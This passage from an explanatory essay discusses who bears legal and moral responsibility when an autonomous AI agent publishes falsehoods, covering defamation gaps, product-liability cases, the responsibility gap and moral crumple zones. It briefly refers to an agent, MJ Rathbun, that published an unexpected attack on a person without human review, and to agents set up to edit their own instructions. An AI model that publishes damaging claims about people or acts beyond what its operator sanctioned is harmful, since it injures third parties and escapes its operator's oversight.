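Defamation law does not cover many of the worst errors an agent could make, such as publishing the wrong closing time for a polling station or a dangerous drug dose, because they are not about a particular person or organization. In most American states and in England, relatives also cannot sue for defamation over a lie about someone who has died.

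People who are hurt by following false information rarely win against the publisher either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which were safe to eat. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The EU's highest court reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

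Judges had good reason for these decisions, because few people would publish anything about medicine if every factual error could lead to a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court has also refused to let governments punish lies simply for being lies. In 2012 it struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. Narrower laws cover cases such as fraud, false advertising and lies meant to move share prices, but they usually require a motive that an agent's operator won't have. When an agent makes an honest mistake about a polling station, the public depends almost entirely on the operator's own checks and corrections.

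### Whether anyone is really to blame

A court can order someone to pay without deciding whether that person deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people normally hold a machine's user responsible because the user can predict and control it. When a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame. Society then has to give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

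MJ Rathbun seems to fit the description, if the operator's account is true. The operator didn't expect the attack, the developer had never heard of Shambaugh, and blaming the software makes little sense.

The usual argument against a gap in responsibility is that the operator chose to deploy the agent. An operator can know that an agent writing about people without human review will sometimes publish something false about one of them, even without foreseeing the particular falsehood. The operator is responsible for taking that risk, much as a driver who looks at a phone is responsible for a crash they didn't intend. On this view, the gap is mostly an illusion that comes from looking for blame at the moment of publication instead of in the important choices made earlier.

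That seems right for an operator who gives an agent a blog, tells it not to ask permission and ignores what it posts. It is less satisfying when several parties made the choices. A volunteer wrote a default file that lets agents edit their own instructions, a company trained the model, and a hobbyist connected the two after reading a tutorial. Each took a small, fairly ordinary risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The hobbyist could easily become that person because the account is in their name.

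Two operators could run identical agents with the same settings for a year, and by luck only one of the agents might libel somebody. Both operators took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one deserves more blame. There is still a good reason for the operator whose agent committed the libel to pay, because otherwise the loss falls on the person who was libeled, who had no say in running the agent.
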